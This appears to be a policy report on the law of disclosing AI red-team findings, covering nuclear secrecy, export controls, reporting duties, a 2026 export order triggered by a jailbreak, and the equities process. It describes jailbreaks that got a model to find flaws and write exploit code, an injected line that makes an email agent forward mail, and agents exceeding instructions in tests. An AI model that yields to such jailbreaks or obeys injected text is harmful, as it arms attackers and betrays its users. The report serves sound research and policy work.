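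The Federation of American Scientists had urged the two sides to settle, and warned that research on recombinant DNA might one day cause a similar conflict. Warren offered the two sides a panel of mediators before issuing the injunction. While the injunction was in force, other newspapers published the secret information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No higher court reviewed Warren's decision, so other judges don't have to follow it.

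### A weapon detail from a chatbot

Suppose a researcher without a clearance is testing a commercial model and it describes a specific component of a nuclear weapon. She has never seen a classified document and doesn't know whether the description is correct.

A model's answer about nuclear weapon design seems to fit the definition of Restricted Data if it is correct and the government hasn't declassified it. The definition has no exception for machine output. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that this could be true even if the model put the answer together from public sources, as Morland did. They think a court would probably hold the model liable for communicating Restricted Data. In practice, the defendant would have to be a person or a company, and the court would have to decide what that defendant had reason to believe.

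The researcher probably hasn't committed a crime by receiving the answer, since the offence of acquiring Restricted Data requires intent to injure the United States or help another nation. Trying to check the answer could get her into trouble. If she emails the text to five physicists, she has communicated it five times, though asking for help with a safety problem is far from intending harm. The physicists most likely to know whether it is correct can't tell her. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data* bars people with access to such data from confirming or expanding on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature. An authoritative confirmation could do more damage than the original text. A leak doesn't automatically declassify the data.

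She could reasonably stop testing, keep one copy offline, and ask the Energy Department how to submit it. Without sending the answer, she can tell the developer that its model answered a question about nuclear weapons. This is less useful to the developer than a full report, but the developer can probably find the conversation in its own logs.

Developers have a larger problem, because Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model's weights might themselves be "born secret" if a company releases them and anyone can extract the information. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and can filter the answers, only the outputs might be. They also note that Warren seemed to take the magazine's "reason to believe" for granted once he had decided the article was harmful. By the same reasoning, a company that has publicly warned about nuclear risks might find it harder to claim ignorance. That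 would be unfortunate, because it would give companies a reason to stop issuing warnings. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds, and they question whether controls on information are the right tool if ordinary people can use models to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

### Testing what a company may not know

A company can't fully test its own model for nuclear secrets, because its staff may not know which answers are secret. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began red teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment. Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used in one before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Firstpost noted that Anthropic disclosed no results.

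After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic found a way to use some of what the testers had learned. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the steps:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon, at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, to separate such conversations from ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
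3. Anthropic generated test prompts, some harmful and some benign, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the test.

The NNSA didn't have to hand over its secrets, nor Anthropic its users' conversations. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

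Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, because the classifier's only errors were missing 5.2% of them. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were benign. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 benign prompts could still wrongly flag 3% or 4% of all benign conversations. Most real conversations about nuclear matters are benign, so even a small error rate could produce many false alarms. In use, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of Middle East news. Anthropic dealt with these by reviewing several flagged conversations together for more context.

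Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the exercise security theatre. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude's training data never contained nuclear secrets. The *Progressive* case suggests one reply, which is that someone may be able to combine public facts into a secret. The NNSA's testers may be able to determine whether Claude could do so, but outsiders can't check because the results are unpublished. The arrangement shows that a government can give a company enough information to build a safeguard without telling it why an answer is dangerous, but not that the safeguard was necessary.

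### Export controls

The Export Administration Regulations cover software and technical information as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces them. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it.

Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export, and the rule doesn't apply to permanent residents. If one of the three researchers were a Chinese doctoral student on a visa, her colleagues might need a licence to show her controlled technology in their own office.

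Export controls could apply to a red team's attack code. The control list covers some technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections. It exempts reporting a flaw to people who can fix it or coordinate the fix, so ordinary disclosure should be safe. Teaching a foreign colleague how to build the attack might not be exempt.

Published information is mostly exempt. BIS's *Published* excludes unclassified technology from the regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution, for example in a library or at an open conference. Exceptions include some encryption software. A neighbouring BIS rule also exempts the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them.

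Red-team researchers might need a licence to show an unpublished method to one colleague, but not after they post it publicly. The exemption for published methods protects open science and keeps the government from licensing speech, but it also makes the riskiest way to disclose a dangerous finding the simplest one legally.

The fundamental research exemption applies only if the researchers are free to publish and haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A university team that agrees to keep jailbreaks confidential, as in the biology bounties, may therefore lose the exemption for that work, which could make it riskier to have a foreign student on the team.

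Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged an earlier version of the export rules because he needed a licence to publish encryption source code online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. The panel's reasoning is still useful to somebody arguing for the right to publish a jailbreak, but it isn't binding precedent.

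### Contracts, clearances and prepublication review

People can give up some of their freedom to publish by signing an agreement. A company might require a contractor to get approval for a paper, or a company running a bounty might forbid participants from mentioning a jailbreak. The agreement doesn't bind someone who hasn't signed it and discovers the same flaw independently, which is a major weakness if the flaw is easy to find.

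A security clearance comes with a nondisclosure agreement that lasts beyond the job. Many agencies require prepublication review, in which officials read a manuscript and ask the author to remove secrets before anyone else sees it. People with access to Restricted Data must submit any material that might contain such data for review before releasing it.

The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of South Vietnam without submitting it for review, as he had agreed in writing to do. Although the government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information, the Supreme Court ruled that Snepp had broken his agreement by skipping the review and had to give the government his profits.

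Suppose an AI researcher spends a year on a government red team, then returns to a university and writes a paper about jailbreaks based entirely on public work. Depending on what she signed, she may have to submit it for government review before publishing. Her reviewers may also worry that her choice of examples reveals what she learned in government, which is the sort of inference that OPSEC is meant to prevent. An expert who has never had a clearance could publish the same paper without waiting for review. A clearance can still be worth having, because she may have seen things that no outsider could study, but she should read the publication terms before she accepts the job.

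### Duties to report flaws to the state

China introduced rules on security flaws in network products in July 2021, and they took effect that September. Three bodies issued the rules, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has general responsibility for supervising such flaws, according to Duan and Xie, lawyers at Han Kun. Vendors must report flaws to the ministry within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. This duty applies whether or not the vendor has a fix.

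According to Garrigues' *China sets new rules*, researchers must also generally wait for a fix before publishing a flaw, and they need government approval to publish during major events. Article 9 of the rules forbids them to disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the company that makes the product, which makes it harder to warn other foreign companies or an outside coordinator. A supplier that fails to report or fix a flaw can be fined up to 500,000 yuan.

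The main objection is that China's intelligence services could exploit a flaw before the vendor fixes it. According to B2B Cyber Security, the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, suspected that some of the previously unknown flaws used by Chinese hackers had come from the ministry's database. That would be hard to prove from outside, but a government that receives unfixed flaws within two days has the opportunity to use them.

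The rules cover security flaws in network products, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as one. A prompt injection that takes over a user's computer probably does, but a phrase that makes a chatbot explain how to pick a lock might count only as a failure of content moderation. Sources also disagree about who has to report. The Record puts the duty on vendors, while Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, puts it on network operators. This may make no difference for a company that runs its own model on its own servers, but it matters more if one company makes the model and another runs it.

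Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of "products with digital elements" to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

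The three researchers' report wouldn't trigger this duty by itself, because they tested in good faith and the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. If the developer then found in its logs that criminals had used the same jailbreak, it would be less clear whether it had to report this. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly enough that it could include a weakness in a safeguard. But the Act covers products and the remote services they need to work, so it may not cover a model that people use only through a website. It may cover an app that relies on the same model. The developer might therefore have to report the jailbreak if criminals exploited it through the app, but not if they did so through the website.

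A company that follows both the Chinese and EU rules may have to tell the Chinese government about a flaw before the EU requires a report. The EU reporting duty also creates a store of sensitive information, but the Act limits the duty to flaws that at least one attacker already knows about.

### Limits on government control

The First Amendment makes American courts very reluctant to allow prior restraint, an order that stops somebody from publishing. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court recognised a narrow exception for information such as troop movements in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart would have allowed such an order only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Judge Warren thought Morland's article met this test. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers partly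 because they were historical and no specific statute prohibited their publication.

A cyber jailbreak would usually be harder to suppress than the hydrogen bomb article. Congress has passed no general law making jailbreaks secret, the developer may be able to fix the flaw within days, and an attacker still has to find a target. A working method for producing a biological weapon would be a stronger case for an injunction, but biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The government would have to rely on another statute or persuade a judge that none was necessary. Warren said he would have issued his injunction even without the Atomic Energy Act, but he didn't have to test that claim.

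President Reagan set a further limit in National Security Decision Directive 189 (1985), which states that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Under the directive, if national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it. Agencies should not restrict the publication of unclassified research unless a statute provides for the restriction.

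The policy requires the government to make a formal decision instead of pressuring researchers informally. Its protection for AI red teams is limited. A federally funded study of why one jailbreak works on many models is probably fundamental research, but a commercial contract to test a chatbot due for release next month probably isn't. The policy also doesn't stop a company from demanding silence, and a later president can change it.

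The OPSEC requirements for federal grantees are in tension with this policy because they also cover unclassified information. A grantee can follow both by protecting laptops and travel plans while publishing the results. If a sponsor wants to remove a jailbreak method from the paper on OPSEC grounds, the researcher has good reason to ask why the method hasn't been classified.

### Unsettled questions for AI findings

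Courts haven't decided whether a jailbreak prompt is mainly speech or mainly a tool. Publishing the text can support a scientific claim, but somebody else can paste it into a model and get attack code. Bernstein's source code was also both speech and a tool. A court might protect a paper that explains the method while allowing the government to act against somebody who sells the exact wording to criminals.

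It is also unclear when information that a model can provide counts as public. If a free model can answer a question, suppressing a paper with the same answer may achieve little. But if the model answers only after a difficult jailbreak, the information would be hard to call "publicly available". The government would have to compare what an ordinary user can get with what the red team got, much as the severity scales do.

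Under export law, a company that let a foreign customer use software on its servers traditionally wasn't necessarily exporting the software. Because the government's order of 12 June 2026 imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, that distinction now affects whether people can use a model at all, as well as what researchers may publish about it.

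## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. By Friday night it had taken both offline worldwide because the US Commerce Department had imposed export controls in response to a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

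### From release to recall

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic gave it the strongest safeguards it had applied to any model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

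Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and was among the first Glasswing partners. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic and the government agree that Amazon found a way past the safeguards but disagree about how much it mattered.

On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to two sources cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. Amazon shared its report with officials that night, and at least five other companies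 had called the administration by Friday morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

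The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any foreign person, wherever that person was, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic shut out everyone because it couldn't reliably check customers' nationality in real time and the order also covered its own foreign staff. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that it is legally unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export.

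Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the list. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it.

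The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that enforces export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

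### Who saw the report, and when

Amazon may have told Anthropic before it told the government, but the evidence is thin. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before Jassy's call, but they give no date or source. Three days earlier, Kahn (2026) had reported in Fortune that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic or why Amazon was testing the safeguards. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make it less likely that Jassy called by chance. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

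If Amazon began testing after the release, as Herrera and Nolan describe, Anthropic had the finding for at most two days before Bessent knew about it.

By Friday evening Anthropic had a written report that it believed was the basis of the order. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had reviewed this report, but that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The two sides may therefore have spent much of Friday arguing about a document without confirming that they were reading the same one.

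Anthropic also shared the report privately with Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a co-author of the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. Most people learned about the finding from her post and from Anthropic's statement. Together they disclosed that the jailbreak existed, which model it affected and roughly how it worked, but neither included the code that demonstrated the exploit.

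The outline of the method came out when hardly anyone could use Fable 5, which made publishing it safer than it might have been, though apparently nobody planned the timing. When the model returned, it had a new classifier that blocked the method.

### What the two sides claimed

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government "reluctantly" issued the order after Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He argued that Anthropic could hardly dismiss "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon"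 because it had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation (quoted in New Kerala, 2026).

Other officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork," one told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking said that if the company had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened".

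The accounts conflict on several points:

| Disputed point | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the government had accepted the release | Anthropic failed to "honor" the recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity | The company says it had explicit approval; a source close to it says officials knew the date and didn't object |
| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Amodei would neither fix the jailbreak nor withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue, and it had 90 minutes |
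| How serious the jailbreak was | It opened the way to a cyberweapon | It was narrow and gave access only to routine defensive work |
| Whether Chinese access was a reason | Officials suspected that a China-linked group had got in, according to Semafor's sources | The White House never raised this when it discussed the jailbreak |

Anthropic's side has claimed both explicit approval and a failure to object, which are different things. The officials' complaint about the executive order is also weak, since the order's review of new models was supposed to be voluntary. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, Anthropic released Fable 5 before the government had set up the clearinghouse that could have approved it.

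Both accounts of the alleged refusal could be true. Anthropic needed up to 18 days to train and test a better classifier, so nobody could have produced one in 90 minutes, and "fix it or withdraw it" left withdrawal as the only option. Anthropic could still have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while the two sides compared evidence, but it evidently chose not to. A pause would have disrupted customers much less than the suspension that followed, although the company couldn't have known this on Friday afternoon.

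The jailbreak also came during an existing dispute between Anthropic and the administration. According to the White House, the administration had threatened export controls weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off a global telecoms company when asked, without any such threat. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Amazon's report may therefore have affected the timing of the government's action more than the decision to act.

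### How serious the finding was

Anthropic's main evidence is a comparison with other models. It gave less capable models the tasks from Amazon's report, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same result as Fable 5. On a severity scale that measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, these results would put the capability gain at or near zero.

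Moussouris agreed that the order was unjustified. She wrote that the requests in the report were defensive and that defenders use the same ability every day to find, fix and test flaws. Anthropic picked her as a reviewer, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has a long record of running disclosure programmes for governments. Officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether another model can find the same flaw.

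On Sunday, 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The letter had about 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories, who included security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, wanted the controls lifted. They accepted that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but argued that other models can do the same and that the order took the best tools away from defenders.

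The letter is good evidence of what security professionals thought of the order but weaker evidence about the jailbreak because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues hadn't read the report. Stamos had at least spoken to technical staff involved. He said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 could produce a "proof of concept", which shows that a flaw is exploitable, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. He added that a user couldn't give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug, and Amazon hadn't claimed otherwise.

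The comparison shows that other models could reproduce Amazon's examples, but it doesn't show what the same jailbreak would have got from Fable 5 on difficult, unfamiliar code, where a stronger model should have the advantage. Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, along with new code in which they had planted some. Weaker models may do well on known flaws partly because their training data described them. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe a test on harder code. Neither Sacks nor the officials who spoke to Axios gave an example of the jailbroken model doing something other models couldn't. On the public evidence Anthropic has the better case, but a few days of such testing would have made it much stronger.

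CAISI could have settled this. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But this is Anthropic's summary of a government body's opinion, and it concerns the safeguards as a whole, which could be that strong and still have one serious weakness.

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic adds that an answer that gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts might attract attention. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken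 the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the first and right about the second. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic later decided that much of this work was safe to allow.

### The same finding under other rules

If Amazon had followed ordinary coordinated disclosure, it would have told only Anthropic and agreed on a date for telling anyone else. Anthropic would probably have rated the jailbreak as minor, since it later described it as a borderline case within the extra margin that its classifiers block for safety. Fable 5 would have stayed online, and Anthropic might have taken months to fix the jailbreak or not fixed it at all. If the officials' fears were justified, a dangerous vulnerability would have remained because of a judgment made by Anthropic, the company with the most to lose from fixing it.

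Amazon might not have been able to keep the agreement either. It sells cloud services to the government, so silence would have been awkward if officials really had asked for its opinion of Fable 5. A rule that finders tell the developer first needs an exception, or at least an agreed answer, for when a government asks a finder directly. Nobody can know, either, whether the National Security Agency would have got its controls that month without Amazon's help.

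If Amazon had sent the same document to Anthropic and CAISI on the same day, the report would have gone to technical staff who could test it, and both sides would have known they had the same text. This is otherwise fairly close to what happened, because Anthropic and the government both knew about the jailbreak within three days of the release. Anthropic had already checked by Friday evening that other models could do similar work, so CAISI could perhaps have run its own comparison before the 90-minute deadline.

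That might have led to a request for a better classifier instead of an order against every foreign user. But Anthropic presented the comparison to officials on Friday, and it didn't change their minds. They might have trusted the same result more from their own testers, or they might have issued the order anyway because they thought Mythos-level models were dangerous in a way that others weren't. Simultaneous reporting also has a drawback if governments respond like this. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

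The three researchers would have found this rule easier to follow than Amazon did. They couldn't have reached the Treasury Secretary in an afternoon, so they would have sent their report to a technical inbox.

If Amazon had published everything on 11 June, independent researchers could have tried the prompts on several models that evening, and the experts who signed the letter could have read what they were defending. The debate about severity would have been much better informed. If Anthropic was right that attackers could already get the same help from weaker models, they would have gained little from publication.

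If Anthropic was wrong, publication would have given attackers a working jailbreak, with no fix ready, for a model that the company says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Amazon couldn't have been sure on 11 June whether Anthropic was right. Publication might also have hastened the order, since officials alarmed by a private report were unlikely to be calmer about a public one. For this finding, simultaneous reporting with a few days for testing looks best because it offers the government an independent check without giving attackers the method, though it would have depended on officials being willing to wait.

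### What Anthropic promised afterwards

Anthropic had to make several promises about security before the government lifted the controls, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic describes them as a mixture of work it was already doing and new proposals:

- Early access: for models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, the government gets the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff on hand to help test them.
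- Notice of jailbreaks: when somebody identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, Anthropic will investigate quickly, tell the appropriate officials, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- Threat reports: the government sees Anthropic's reports on how people misuse its models before the public does.
- Joint work: Anthropic will set up teams for shared research priorities, provide computing power for government tests, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

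These promises contain no dates or quantities. Two of them depend on whether a jailbreak is "significant" and whether a model "materially" advances the frontier, which Anthropic presumably decides, at least at first. The Amazon jailbreak prompted the commitment on significant jailbreaks, but Anthropic considered it minor and so might not have had to tell the government about it. That commitment needs a clearer threshold, such as a level on the severity scale.

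Work on the shared standard has moved forward. Anthropic drafted a severity scale, and the Frontier Model Forum followed with a framework. Anthropic also opened the HackerOne programme it had announced alongside the commitments.

The promises of early access and private notice are harder to check, because outsiders can't tell whether they were kept unless Anthropic or the government confirms it. A system card could say which officials tested a model and for how long, and CAISI could publish the dates. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November, which leaves outsiders more dependent on what Anthropic says. The access commitment also covers only the US government, so Anthropic didn't break it in September when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release.

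## What government and defence testers disclose

Under the promises Anthropic made in June 2026 to get its models back, the US government will see more findings before anyone else does. What the public learns depends on which agency did the testing. Civil testers such as CAISI used to publish some of their results. Military and intelligence testers publish much less, and some of their reasons for withholding results don't apply to a company or a university.

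Suppose an army flies drones with a vision model that picks out enemy vehicles, and its red team discovers that the model fails to detect any vehicle with a certain pattern painted on the roof. The maker of a consumer drone would warn its customers and send out a new model. The army can't warn its units through any channel the enemy reads, and it might need months to retrain the model, test it and install it on every drone. Until then, an enemy that learned of the pattern could hide its vehicles by painting it on them. If the red team tested over one kind of terrain, its report might also show where the army expects to fight. And if the pattern works on the enemy's drones too, the army could use it to hide its own vehicles, and will probably want to keep it secret.

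### What three defence programmes have published

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) introduced SABER, a 24-month programme. Through it, the US military's research agency is building a red team to attack AI-controlled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. Researchers had already fooled such systems, but mostly in laboratories where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. On its programme page, *SABER*, the agency describes the risks to AI systems on the battlefield as "largely unknown".

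DARPA also answered about a hundred questions from would-be contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The answers show how closely testing is tied to attack. SABER assesses weaknesses but "is not interested in defense", although the red team will give feedback to the people who run the target systems. The program's scope includes ways of attacking an adversary's AI-controlled drones.

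Anyone who joins SABER's exercises needs a security clearance, and universities must keep people who aren't US citizens away from the classified parts. DARPA doesn't treat SABER as fundamental research, so it must approve every paper before the researchers submit it. It expects contractors to do much of the work between exercises in unclassified settings. SABER targets smaller models that interpret images and other sensor data. Large language models, and therefore jailbreaks, are out of scope. The public pages mention kinds of attack, such as poisoned training data and printed patches that confuse a camera, but give no results. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the programme was probably still running at the end of 2026.

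The Pentagon has been more open about less sensitive uses of AI. In January 2025 its Chief Digital and AI Office announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had tested chatbots for military medicine. They compared three popular language models at summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many of these could have harmed a patient, but military doctors could learn from the announcement that they shouldn't trust such a chatbot without checking it.

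The National Security Agency (NSA) set up an AI Security Center in 2023 and later renamed it the Super Intelligence Security Center. The centre mostly publishes advice to defenders. On 16 October 2026 it joined CAISI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents exceed their instructions during training or testing. The last practice, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, is to share details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The three agencies also want organisations to report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA.

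This advice covers accidents like those in the tests by Irregular and UK AISI. It doesn't cover most of what a red team finds, because an incident has to involve an action nobody instructed. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, an action caused by a prompt injection counts as instructed. The hijacking attack that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent and the three researchers' jailbreak would therefore not count as incidents.

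### The equities process

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can protect everyone who runs the program by telling the vendor, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to break into a foreign government's computers. This choice is called an equities decision because different parts of the government have different stakes, or equities, in the outcome.

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from the Obama administration, to decide whether to disclose software flaws. The Trump administration published the process's charter on 15 November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) reported that officials were under pressure at the time because the government had been hoarding flaws and had lost control of classified hacking tools that others then used in large attacks.

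Under the charter, a flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. It then goes through these steps:

1. The agency that found the flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, they try to reach a consensus. Failing that, an Equities Review Board votes.
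4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

The board has members from the Departments of State, Justice, Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and the Treasury, and from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. Its members can also choose an option between the two main outcomes, such as telling some organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, informing allies at a classified level, or limiting how the government's own agencies use the flaw.

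The charter lists four groups of considerations, and most of them mean something different for a jailbreak:

| Consideration | For a software flaw | For a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | How many people use the product, whether others will find the flaw, and whether a patch would protect users | The people at risk may never have used the model, and a fix may stop only some versions of the jailbreak |
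| Intelligence and operations | Whether the flaw gives access to something valuable, and whether agencies have another way in | The harmful output is worth little to an agency that can get the model without safeguards |
| Commerce | How vendors would react if they learned that the government had known | Much the same, except that developers could also withdraw the access they give testers voluntarily |
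| International relations | How allies would react | Allies may use the same model, or test it themselves |

A jailbreak may not qualify for the process. The charter excludes, among other things, misuse of a device's available features, and a lawyer could argue that a jailbreak falls under this exclusion because the user only types text into a box meant for text. The requirement that a flaw be new is also hard to apply. If a known jailbreak stops working and an analyst restores it by changing two sentences, the board would have to decide whether the result counts as a new flaw.

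If the board did consider a jailbreak in an American model that runs on its developer's servers, the decision to tell the developer should usually be easy. The government gains almost nothing by keeping the jailbreak secret, because developers already give official testers versions with fewer safeguards. Once told, the developer can change the model for every user at once. The charter also allows agreements with private companies to restrict what the government does with a flaw, so an agreement that CAISI will report its findings to the developer might settle the matter before the board meets.

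Deciding whether to disclose a jailbreak is harder when the model is foreign. Suppose the NSA finds one in a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Telling the developer won't fix the copies people already have, and it may also amount to telling the Chinese government, if China's reporting rules cover the flaw. But keeping the jailbreak secret achieves little, since it gives American spies nothing they couldn't get from a model at home, and it leaves Americans who have built products on the Chinese model exposed.

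In September 2025, the US government's CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. The finding was useful to anyone choosing a model. It also suited the Commerce Department, which wanted customers to buy American, so politics can be a reason to publish a flaw as well as to hide one. CAISI could publish safely because the technique was already public and it only needed to give the rate.

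The equities process fits prompt injection better. Suppose a foreign ministry uses an AI agent to sort its email, and an NSA analyst finds that a hidden line of text makes the agent forward everything to an outside address. That finding has the same intelligence value as a flaw in an email server. If American hospitals use the same agent, there is also a familiar defensive case for disclosure. The board would probably know how to weigh the two, but it would still have to ask whether the developer can fix the problem and whether the same text works on American agents.

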